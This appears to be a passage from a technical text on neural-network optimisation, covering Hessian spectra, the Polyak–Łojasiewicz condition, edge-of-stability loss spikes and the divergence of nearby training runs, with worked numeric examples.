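The double well has one direction and two isolated minima. Networks have far more directions, and most of them are almost flat.

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun (2016) computed Hessians of small networks before and after training. A large cluster of eigenvalues lay near zero and grew with the number of surplus parameters. A few eigenvalues were large and depended on the data. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained networks with 4,000 to 5,500 parameters to sort points into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes. The number of large eigenvalues was typically equal or close to the number of classes. On a set of 1,000 handwritten digits, widening the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units added eigenvalues near zero but left the large ones almost unchanged.

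Some eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss were still negative after training had stopped making visible progress, so the runs had not, strictly speaking, reached a local minimum. These negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the largest positive ones.

Part of the explanation is a symmetry. In the two-weight network, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the product w₁w₂, and so every prediction, unchanged. The minima therefore form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, instead of isolated points. At (1, 1) the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, with the zero eigenvalue in the direction along the curve.

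Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, extended this idea to larger networks. If the layers are purely linear, each layer can undo any invertible transformation of the one before it, which creates many exactly flat directions. The usual non-linear functions between layers break most of these symmetries, but only weakly, so those directions are slightly curved. They trained a network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. From the dimensions of the data, they predicted about 900 strongly curved directions, or 0.2 per cent of the total. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the actual Hessian covered 95 per cent of this predicted set, so the remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors must lie almost entirely in the nearly flat directions.

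A shortage of data could also explain the many eigenvalues near zero. Close to a good fit, the Hessian is approximately a sum of rank-one terms, one per training example and output, so if the model has more parameters than there are terms, many eigenvalues must be close to zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) shows that this can't be the only cause, because the cluster near zero remains when the examples far outnumber the parameters. Arjevani traces the cluster to a nearby configuration whose Hessian is exactly symmetric. The trained network is a slight distortion of that configuration.

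Measurements on the largest models are much rougher. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian eigenvalues of an OpenAI language model with about 120 billion parameters and found very large negative ones. They ran only ten iterations of their method, on text that the model may never have trained on, and they call the resulting plot indicative. It therefore doesn't show that training ended at a saddle point.

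Flat directions slow convergence without necessarily raising the loss. Suppose one direction has curvature 10 and another has curvature 0.001. The steep direction limits the step size η to below 0.2. With η = 0.1, each step removes only one part in 10,000 of the remaining distance to the minimum in the shallow direction, so shrinking that distance to 37 per cent of its starting value takes 10,000 steps, or 51 epochs at 196 steps each. A distance of 1 in the shallow direction adds just 0.0005 to the loss, compared with 5 in the steep one, so the training loss appears to have converged long before the parameters have.

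Slightly negative curvature has a similar effect. With curvature −0.001 and the same step size, the escape formula implies that escaping from a distance of 0.001 takes about 69,000 steps, or over 350 epochs. The small negative eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues found may belong to directions in which the run had not had time to move.

Flat directions can also connect solutions that seem to lie in separate basins. Sagun and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 1,000, then continued from the same parameters with batches of 32. The training loss jumped at the switch, and the final accuracy was about one percentage point higher, as if the run had moved to a better basin. But they found no barrier in the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. Because the second phase continued the first, this is weaker evidence about solutions from unrelated runs.

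### Non-convex losses that still shrink to a floor

Not every non-convex loss causes these difficulties. In 1963 Boris Polyak used a condition that limits how small the gradient can be when the loss is above its minimum:

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F_min) for all w and some μ > 0.

It is now called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, because Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in the same year. Every μ-strongly convex function satisfies it with the same μ. Some non-convex functions also satisfy it, but they can't have stationary points above the global minimum, because the left side would be zero there and the right side would not.

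Putting the condition into the one-step inequality from the start of this section gives

E[F(w_new) − F_min] ≤ (1 − ημ)(F(w) − F_min) + Lη²σ²/2,

and repeating it for T steps gives

E[F(w_T) − F_min] ≤ (1 − ημ)^T (F(w₀) − F_min) + ηLσ²/(2μ).

As in the convex case, the error falls geometrically to a noise floor proportional to the step size, but the derivation doesn't use convexity. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) proved a close variant in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, with a bound on the size of the stochastic gradients in place of the noise variance.

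Their example of a non-convex function that qualifies is w² + 3 sin²w, with μ = 1/32. Its curvature, 2 + 6 cos 2w, ranges from −4 to 8. Gradient descent from w = 3 with η = 1/8 passes through the region of negative curvature between about 2.19 and 0.96. It slows down there, but its gradient stays above 1.5, and after eight steps the loss has fallen from 9.06 to 0.001. The bound guarantees a reduction of only 0.4 per cent per step, because μ is a conservative value and has to hold everywhere.

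Comparing four functions separates the effect of convexity from that of the PŁ condition:

| Loss | Convex | PŁ condition | Gradient descent with a small constant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | yes | holds | error shrinks by a fixed factor |
| w⁴/4 | yes | fails near 0 | error shrinks ever more slowly |
| w² + 3 sin²w | no | holds | error shrinks geometrically |
| w⁴/4 − w²/2 | no | fails at 0 | run can stall at the hilltop |

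Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, proved that for smooth losses and gradient descent with a fixed step, the PŁ condition is necessary and sufficient for the excess loss to shrink geometrically. So negative curvature alone does not stop the optimisation error from falling to a floor. The obstacle is stationary points above the global minimum, which a convex loss cannot have.

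The condition can hold even when the loss has flat directions. Garrigos and Gower give the example of least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model, which always satisfies the condition, even when many parameter settings fit equally well. The two-weight network satisfies it wherever w₁² + w₂² is at least μ, because its squared gradient is exactly 2(w₁² + w₂²) times its loss. The condition therefore holds all along the curve of minima and fails only around the saddle point at the origin.

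### How far this applies to neural networks

Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have stationary points where the loss is above its global minimum, so the loss can't satisfy the PŁ condition everywhere. The condition may still hold in the region that a training run crosses.

For very wide networks, several groups have proved such results. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, worked with networks of ordinary width, using a condition that Sourav Chatterjee introduced in 2022. Consider a ball of radius r around the starting parameters, and suppose that within it the squared gradient is at least α times the loss. The condition is

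4F(w₀) < r²α.

The formula takes this form because moving a small distance downhill lowers the square root of the loss by at least √α/2 times that distance. The loss must then reach zero within a distance of 2√(F(w₀)/α). The condition ensures that this distance is less than r, so the run reaches a perfect fit before it can leave the region where the gradient is large enough.

An and Lu proved that SGD with a small constant step then converges geometrically to zero loss, with a probability that approaches 1 as the starting loss gets smaller. They also assume that the loss stays above some positive level near the edge of the ball. Their examples are networks whose input dimension is at least the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has an input dimension of 3,072 and 50,000 training pictures, so a network trained on all of it is outside this class.

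The noise must also shrink in proportion to the loss, which requires that the network can fit every example exactly. An and Lu constructed a case with bounded noise and a decaying step size in which the run leaves the ball with probability 1. On a strongly convex loss, the same noise would only raise the error at which a constant-step run levels off, because the gradient pulls the parameters back from any distance. A local condition doesn't guarantee this pull once the run has left the ball.

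In practice, neural networks, like convex models, can reach a lower loss when the step size shrinks. Mertikopoulos and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a constant step size. They then repeated the last part of training from several checkpoints between epochs 69 and 94, with a step size that shrank like 1/t. Every one of these runs ended with a lower training loss than the constant-step run, as expected if the noise floor is proportional to the step size. So the constant-step run had not reached the bottom of its region, but the experiment doesn't show whether a lower minimum existed elsewhere.

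## When does the training loss itself rise during training, and why does it settle?

The training loss can rise for two reasons. Gradient noise raises it by a small, limited amount when the gradient is already small. A step size that is too large for the curvature can raise it much further. This second rise never ends on a bowl-shaped loss, but on a neural network it usually stops, because the growing oscillation moves the parameters to a flatter region where the same step size is stable.

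### The one-step inequality

The previous section bounded the change in training loss over one step for η up to 1/L. Without that restriction, the bound is

E F(w_new) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

The middle term comes from the full gradient and lowers the loss if η is below 2/L. The last term comes from the noise and is never negative. For η below 2/L, the bound therefore allows the expected loss to rise only where

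‖∇F(w)‖² < ηLσ²/(2 − ηL).

On the bowl, the bound is exact and the squared gradient is w². With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the right side is 0.0526, which is the noise floor found earlier. The loss therefore rises on average only when w² is below that floor.

On a non-convex loss the gradient is also small near saddle points, but there the bound overestimates the loss after a step, because noise raises the loss only along directions of positive curvature. At the hilltop of the double well, for example, the curvature is −1, so a small noisy step lowers the loss on average.

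If η exceeds 2/L, the middle term can raise the loss even without noise. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) call the noise-free inequality the descent lemma in *Self-Stabilization* and note that it is tight for quadratic losses. The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so steps above the limit make the loss grow forever, as in the earlier example with η = 2.1.

### A spike that ends by itself

In the two-weight network, the curvature changes from place to place. The loss is F(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2, where a and b are the weights, and the sharpness at each point on the curve of minima, ab = 1, is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). With a step size of η = 0.15, the limit 2/η is 13.3, so the step size is safe at the first minimum and too large at the second.

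Let r = ab − 1 be the network's error. The gradient is (rb, ra), and multiplying out one step gives

r_new = r(1 − η(a² + b²)) + η²r²(1 + r),

(a² − b²)_new = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

Suppose the run starts at a = 4 and b = 0.26, very close to a minimum that is too sharp. The first factor is then −1.41, so the error changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.4 at every step. By the second equation, a² − b² shrinks, very slowly at first and faster as the error grows. On the curve of minima, (a² + b²)² equals (a² − b²)² + 4, so the nearby minimum gets flatter as a² − b² shrinks.

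| Step | ab − 1 | Training loss | a² − b² | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.0008 | 15.93 | 16.07 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.012 | 15.92 | 16.09 |
| 8 | 0.609 | 0.185 | 15.79 | 16.12 |
| 12 | 1.900 | 1.804 | 14.15 | 15.29 |
| 13 | −2.222 | 2.468 | 13.00 | 13.23 |
| 14 | 2.050 | 2.102 | 11.56 | 13.07 |
| 16 | 0.935 | 0.437 | 9.80 | 10.54 |
| 18 | 0.229 | 0.026 | 9.55 | 9.86 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 9.54 | 9.76 |

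The loss rises about 3,000-fold in 13 steps. At step 13, a² + b² drops below 13.3, and from then on the error shrinks. The run ends near (3.10, 0.32), at a minimum with sharpness 9.74. It never returns to the minimum it started near, because a² − b² has permanently decreased.

The outcome depends on the step size. With η = 0.12, the curvature limit is 16.7 and the same start converges without a spike. With η = 0.3, the run diverges, and |ab − 1| passes 1,000 at the seventh step. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) described these three regimes for wide networks and called them the lazy, catapult and divergent phases, where a catapult is a spike like the one in the table. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a milder example with two parameters and η = 0.95, in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps and the run settles where the curvature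 is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11.

How far below 2/η the sharpness ends depends on the loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, observed that it often ends well below 2/η on simple non-convex problems such as matrix factorisation, but only slightly below on neural networks. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studied losses of the form l(ab) and found that runs that start slightly too sharp end just below 2/η if the derivatives of l at its minimum satisfy 3(l‴)² > l″l⁗. The usual loss for two-way classification meets this condition, but the squared loss does not, because both sides are zero. The size of the spike also matters. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) includes a run on a four-weight network in which the loss was already 5.1 when the sharpness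 crossed 2/η, and the sharpness ended relatively far below that limit.

### Networks reach the limit during training

The example started at a point that was already too sharp, but neural networks usually start well below the limit, and training raises their sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They used the full training set at every step, so σ² was zero and noise could not explain any rise in the loss. When they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using η = 2/600, its sharpness climbed almost continuously until the network classified 99 per cent of them correctly. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

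With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 partway through training. The parameters then oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction, as they would on a bowl too steep for the step size. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably. The loss spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200, then resumed falling, with many small rises along the way. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it in fully connected and convolutional networks, a language model and standard image classifiers. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows it at a step size of 0.5, where the sharpness of a three-layer network levels off near 2/η = 4.

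Changing the step size during training shows that the optimiser, not the loss surface, sets the level at which the sharpness settles. Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness had levelled off, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

Avoiding the edge would make training much slower. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG network, a standard image classifier, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would therefore require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. For such networks, training at a reasonable speed normally means that the training loss occasionally rises.

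Progressive sharpening is a pattern seen in experiments, with exceptions. It is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, sharpness typically falls at the end of training because confident predictions flatten the loss. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises, and the rise still lacked a theoretical explanation in later work.

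### Why the oscillation limits itself

Damian and colleagues explained why the run doesn't diverge at the edge. Let S be the sharpness, x the displacement from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, and y = S − 2/η the excess over the limit. A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, which gives

x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy)x.

So the oscillation grows when y is positive and shrinks when y is negative.

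The displacement also adds about Sx²/2 to the loss. Since S varies from place to place, this extra loss has a slope of its own, (x²/2)∇S, in the other directions. A step against that slope lowers the sharpness. Write β for ‖∇S‖², and α for the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, which is −∇F·∇S. Then

y_new ≈ y + η(α − βx²/2).

While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once the sharpness passes the limit, x grows exponentially. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and it falls below the limit before the oscillation dies down. Then the cycle starts again. A quadratic approximation of the loss misses this effect because it treats the sharpness as constant.

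In the two-weight network the spike happened only once, because the gradient is zero along the whole curve of minima, so α is zero there and the sharpness does not rise again. In a network that is still learning, α is usually positive, and the spikes recur.

Damian and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the run stays close to the path of gradient descent constrained to sharpness at most 2/η. One assumption is that only one eigenvalue is at the limit. The oscillation increases with α and decreases with β. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02, a network became unstable after about 2,200 steps, and its sharpness then hovered around the predicted value of 2/η = 100.

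Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, simplified the analysis by averaging over the oscillation. They derived a smooth path, the central flow, on which the sharpness never exceeds 2/η. The mean squared oscillation v must then be exactly large enough to cancel progressive sharpening, which again gives v = 2α/β for one unstable direction. The curvature in that direction is 2/η, so

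average training loss ≈ loss on the central flow + v/η.

The loss never rises along the central flow. The visible rises come from the oscillation around it, which can add a lot to the loss. At η = 0.01, for example, an oscillation with variance v = 0.01 adds 1.

They tested this on a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900. The loss then rose, and the sharpness fell quickly. A second eigenvalue reached the limit around step 3,600. The central flow predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillation in each unstable direction. It also stayed close to the real parameters, while the ordinary small-step approximation drifted away from them. The method works less well at very large step sizes and after large spikes. Its derivation is informal, and it covers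 only training on the full data set.

The first spike may be partly avoidable. *Edge Flow* (2026), a smooth model of the same regime, suggests that the spike comes from taking too coarse a step through a sudden turn. In tests on a small three-layer network, taking smaller steps in the model or adding a little noise along the sharpest direction reduced the spike. Neither change removed the mechanism that limits the sharpness.

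### Training with small batches

With small batches, the sharpness of the full training loss usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. The explanation above may still apply to SGD, because Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, which they called Batch Sharpness. To compute it, they took the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, then averaged over batches, weighting each by its squared gradient norm.

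The earlier examples with losses w²/2 and 3w²/2 show why Batch Sharpness can be larger than the ordinary sharpness. The full loss has sharpness 2. The single-example gradients are w and 3w, so their weights are 1 and 9, and Batch Sharpness is (1 × 1 + 9 × 3)/10 = 2.8. This limits η to 0.71 instead of the exact 0.8 found earlier, so the criterion is only approximate here. Andreyev and Beneventano's theorem includes a correction that grows with η.

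Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size, in a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Occasionally, several unusually sharp batches came in a row by chance and the loss spiked, after which Batch Sharpness returned to 2/η.

Noisy gradients also make SGD oscillate, so an oscillating loss alone doesn't show that training is at the edge. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished noise from curvature as the cause by raising the step size or shrinking the batch during training. Oscillations driven by noise then grow only somewhat, but if curvature drives them, the loss spikes and the parameters move to a flatter region. In their experiments, the loss spiked only if Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old limit and the new one, so it could not have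 triggered the spikes.

Noise can also explain why the ordinary sharpness stays lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, added noise of variance s² along the sharpest direction to the first of Damian and colleagues' equations. The noise now adds η²s² to the expected x² at each step. To keep x² steady at 2α/β, the factor 1 + ηy must be slightly below 1, and solving for y gives an average sharpness of about

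2/η − ηβs²/(4α).

On 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200, they measured a sharpness of 207.8 with the full data set, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered it from 202 to 131. The formula implies that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/B, since s² does, but the measured gap shrank somewhat faster, as B to the power −1.27. Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law across their networks and step sizes, so the formula probably leaves out something that affects the gap. It treats α, β and the direction of greatest curvature as fixed, although all of them depend on the path training has taken.

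Most practical training also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, or an adaptive method such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter. With the full data set and the common momentum value of 0.9, the limit rises from 2/η to 3.8/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) restarted small-batch runs from saved checkpoints with slightly altered settings. Destabilising changes caused spikes and stabilising changes did not, so these runs were at an edge too. *The Road Taken* (2026) found that the measured edge is sometimes above or below the predicted one, by an amount that depends heavily on the optimiser.

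### Spikes in large training runs

The loss also spikes during the training of large language models. The developers of *K2-V2* (2025) found that the vast majority of its spikes fell in the first 40 per cent of pretraining, even counting those they had erased by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists three candidate explanations for such spikes (catapults, crossings of the stability limit and escapes from a basin) but does not determine which is right.

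Smaller-scale experiments support the view that the step size matters. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), models with 1.4 billion parameters became unstable in different ways at different step sizes. In the fast spikes, a few tokens (the words or word fragments that the model predicts) had very large losses, above 100. Leaving out as little as 0.2 per cent of the tokens removed the major spikes, but the training loss then converged less well overall. A spike in the average loss can therefore come from a tiny part of the data. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) found that the limit on sharpness affects some examples more than others, even with the full data set.

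Other mechanisms could also contribute. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traced spikes to the scaling that Adam applies to its steps. In image classifiers trained on 1,000 pictures, the spikes coincided with the rescaled curvature along the gradient approaching 2/η, rather than the largest rescaled eigenvalue approaching it. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026) analysed normalisation, which rescales a model's internal signals. Normalisation can keep early training stable while gradually raising the effective step size, until the direction of the weights becomes unstable. That instability then lowers the effective step size, which ends the spike. This feedback resembles self-stabilisation, where the instability also removes its own cause. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes some spikes to normalisation combined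 with weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights during training.

### Convex losses can spike too

The training loss can also rise and then settle on a convex problem. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss varies with the parameters, because an example that the model classifies very confidently contributes almost no curvature. If a line or plane through the origin can separate the two classes, the loss keeps falling and its surface gets flatter as the parameters grow.

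Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that on such data gradient descent eventually settles for any constant step size η, however large. One of their examples has four data points in two dimensions. With the weights at zero, the loss starts at 0.693. The first step lowers it to 0.687 with η = 4, but raises it to 3.68 with η = 32, because the model now confidently misclassifies two of the four points. Once the loss is below 1/η, which is about 0.031 for η = 32, it falls at every later step. Wu and colleagues proved that, for large η, the loss gets below 1/η within a number of steps proportional to η.

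Runs whose loss rises at first can end with a lower loss. With T steps and a step size η proportional to T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. On one data set, every run whose loss never rises has a loss of at least order 1/T. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) connected these results to self-stabilisation. They showed that, for symmetric separable data, oscillation across the direction that best separates the classes pushes the parameters further along that direction, where the curvature is lower.

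If no line or plane separates the classes, the minimum is at a finite point and the curvature there is fixed. Suppose there are two examples with the same input, 1, and opposite labels. The loss is the average of ln(1 + e^w) and ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its minimum is 0.693 at w = 0, where the curvature is 1/4, so the step-size limit 2/L is 8. With η = 10 and a start at w = 0.1, the first steps multiply w by about −1.5. The curvature is lower far from the minimum, so the growth stops and w ends up alternating between 1.78 and −1.78. The loss rises to 1.04 and stays there, although the problem is convex and the gradients contain no noise.

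Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, found that larger steps on real data produce cycles of growing length and eventually chaos. Choosing a step size to suit the curvature at the minimum does not always prevent cycles. They proved that in one dimension every run converges if η is at most 1/λ, where λ is the largest curvature at the minimum. For any step size between 1/λ and 2/λ, they could construct a data set on which some runs end in a cycle, and with more parameters this can happen even below 1/λ. These step sizes are still above 2/L, because λ can be much smaller than the greatest curvature elsewhere. The constructions use a few very large examples, which *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) describes as outliers, so they may have little bearing on data whose examples are all of similar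 size.

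## Why does the gap between two nearly identical runs grow on a non-convex loss, and why does it level off?

Two runs that start at nearly the same point move apart where the loss between them curves downward and move together where it curves upward. A convex loss never curves downward, so the gap between the runs cannot grow if the steps are small enough and both runs use the same data. On a non-convex loss, the gap can grow by a nearly constant factor at every step until each run settles in its own basin.

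### How one step changes the gap

Let u and v be the parameters of the two runs, and suppose that both runs use the same batch at every step. Subtracting one update from the other gives

u_new − v_new = (u − v) − η(∇F(u) − ∇F(v)),

where F is the loss on that batch. If the runs are close together, the difference between the gradients is approximately the Hessian H times the gap, so

u_new − v_new ≈ (I − ηH)(u − v),

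where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Kwok and colleagues derive this recursion and conclude that the run gap can grow at most exponentially, at a rate that depends on the curvature.

Along a main direction with curvature c, one step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 for curvature 1, 1 for curvature 0, and 1.1 for curvature −1. Curvature above 2/η also widens the gap, just as it makes a single run oscillate out of a minimum.

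When the loss curves differently in different directions, the gap between the runs soon lies mostly along the direction with the most negative curvature. At the origin of the two-weight network, the curvatures are 1 and −1. If two runs near the origin differ by 0.001 in each of these directions, then after 20 steps with η = 0.1 the gap is 0.0001 in the first direction and 0.0067 in the second. Along flat directions, the gap doesn't change. For example, runs that end at (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909) on that network's curve of minima stay 0.135 apart however long training continues.

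If H is the average Hessian along the straight line between the two runs, the recursion is exact no matter how far apart they are. This average also explains why the growth stops.

If gradient noise is the same for both runs, it cancels out of the gap between them. In the guessing model with ten examples and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, whichever example both runs draw. Two runs that start 0.002 apart are 0.00000005 apart after ten epochs, although each is typically still 0.23 from the minimum because of the noise floor. If the runs draw their examples independently, the noise no longer cancels, so the gap can rise from zero to a plateau even on a convex loss. In this model, the gap typically settles at about 0.32.

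### The largest possible expansion

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) collects three bounds on the expansion factor, the largest factor by which one gradient step can multiply the distance between any two points.

| Loss | Step size | Expansion factor at most |
|---|---|---|
| L-smooth | any | 1 + ηL |
| L-smooth and convex | at most 2/L | 1 |
| L-smooth and μ-strongly convex | at most 2/(L + μ) | 1 − ηLμ/(L + μ) |

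Smoothness alone ensures that the two gradients differ by at most L times the gap. In the worst case, this difference pushes the runs directly apart.

The convex bound comes from expanding the squared gap after a step:

‖u − v‖² − 2η(∇F(u) − ∇F(v))·(u − v) + η²‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖².

For a convex L-smooth loss, the product in the middle term is at least ‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖²/L. The new squared gap is therefore at most

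‖u − v‖² − η(2/L − η)‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖²,

which is no larger than the old one as long as η ≤ 2/L. Strong convexity raises the lower bound on the product by an amount proportional to ‖u − v‖², so the gap must shrink.

These are worst-case factors, and the real ones are often smaller. On the bowl with η = 0.1, the third bound is 0.95, but the gap is actually multiplied by 0.9 at each step. On the double well between −1 and 1, where L = 2, the first bound is 1.2 because smoothness alone would allow a curvature of −2. The lowest curvature there is −1, so the true factor never exceeds 1.1. Over 66 steps, a factor of 1.2 would multiply the gap by about 168,000, and a factor of 1.1 by about 540.

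The convex bound fails for losses with kinks, which are not smooth. On the loss |w| with η = 0.1, runs at 0.01 and −0.01 step over the kink to −0.09 and 0.09, so their gap grows ninefold in one step. Here the next step brings them back, but with many parameters the growth can accumulate. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) cites a 2020 lower bound for full gradient descent on such losses, which shows that the gap between runs on two data sets that differ in one example can reach the order of ηG√T + ηGT/n, where G is the bound on the gradient norm. The paper finds that rounding the parameters to a fixed grid has a similar effect even on smooth convex losses. On a grid with spacing 0.01, rounding turns 0.0049 and 0.0051 into 0 and 0.01, making the gap 50 times larger.

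### Two runs on either side of a hilltop

Suppose one run starts at w = 0.001 and the other at w = −0.001, with η = 0.1, ten steps per epoch and no gradient noise. On the bowl, each step multiplies the gap between them by 0.9. On the double well, the first run is the slow start beside the hilltop from an earlier section, and the second is at −w whenever the first is at w. The average curvature between them is w² − 1, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1(w² − 1) = 1.1 − 0.1w².

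| Epoch | Gap on the bowl | Gap on the double well | Average curvature between the runs, double well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00200 | 0.002 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00024 | 0.013 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.090 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.233 | −0.99 |
| 6 | below 0.00001 | 0.586 | −0.91 |
| 7 | below 0.00001 | 1.266 | −0.60 |
| 8 | below 0.00001 | 1.838 | −0.16 |
| 9 | below 0.00001 | 1.980 | −0.02 |
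| 10 | below 0.00001 | 1.998 | 0.00 |

On the double well, the gap grows by almost exactly 10 per cent per step for the first five epochs. It passes 1 at step 67, about as many steps as a single run takes to leave the hilltop. Growth has slowed by then, and the gap levels off at 2.

A smaller starting distance only delays the separation, just as it delays the escape of a single run. Runs that started at 0.0001 and −0.0001 would still end 2 apart.

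### What stops the growth

The gap levels off because the curvature is positive inside each basin. The curvature at the floors is 2, so once a run is near its floor, each step multiplies its distance from that floor by 0.8. Each run therefore settles at its floor, which fixes the distance between them. Along the line between the two floors, the negative curvature on the hill exactly cancels the positive curvature near both ends, so the average curvature between the runs is zero and the gap stays constant.

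The gap cannot keep growing exponentially if the parameters stay within a limited region. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) estimates the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby networks separate. In practice the starting gap cannot be infinitely small, so after a finite time it reaches the size of the region that the runs occupy. The rate therefore has to be estimated from the steps before that point.

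Shrinking step sizes can also stop the growth, sometimes too early. If the two runs on the double well halve their step size after every epoch, starting from η = 0.1, the gap grows by a factor of only about 7, however long training lasts. It levels off at 0.014 with both runs still next to the hilltop and the loss close to its starting value. The gap curve has the same shape as before, but neither run has reached a minimum.

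A penalty on large parameters both confines the runs and weakens the negative curvature. Adding λw²/2 to the loss raises the curvature by λ everywhere. With λ = 0.5, the gap on the double well grows by at most 5 per cent per step and levels off at 1.41, because the minima have moved to ±0.71. With λ of 1 or more, the hilltop disappears and the loss is convex. For L-smooth losses, Hardt and colleagues bound the expansion factor of the penalised step by 1 + η(L − λ), which is below 1 if λ exceeds L. Some training procedures instead move the parameters back into a fixed convex region whenever they leave it. This projection never increases the gap between two runs, and it keeps the gap from exceeding the region's diameter.

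If the step size is too large for the curvature at the minima, the gap may never settle. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows, on a small non-convex loss, that gradient descent becomes chaotic at sufficiently large step sizes, and argues that the same is likely for real networks. The double well with η = 2 can be solved exactly. The update is w ← 3w − 2w³. If w = √2 sin θ, the new value is √2 sin 3θ, so every step triples θ. Runs that start at 0.1 and 0.101 are 0.6 apart after nine steps. From then on, their distance fluctuates between 0 and 2.83, averaging about 1.15, and never converges. Averaged over many pairs of runs, the gap would still appear to rise and level off.

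### When one training example differs

The runs so far differed in their starting points. Two runs can also start at the same point and train on data sets that differ in one example. The gap is then zero until SGD draws that example, and each later draw of it can widen the gap again.

Hardt and colleagues turned this into a recursion. Suppose that each step uses one example and that both runs draw the same position in their data sets. With probability 1 − 1/n the example is the same for both, and the gap grows by at most the expansion factor. Otherwise the two gradients can differ by up to 2G, which adds at most 2ηG to the gap. For expansion factors of at least 1 the expected gap therefore satisfies

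E(gap_new) ≤ (expansion factor) × E(gap) + 2ηG/n,

and for strongly convex losses they use the same recursion with a factor below 1.

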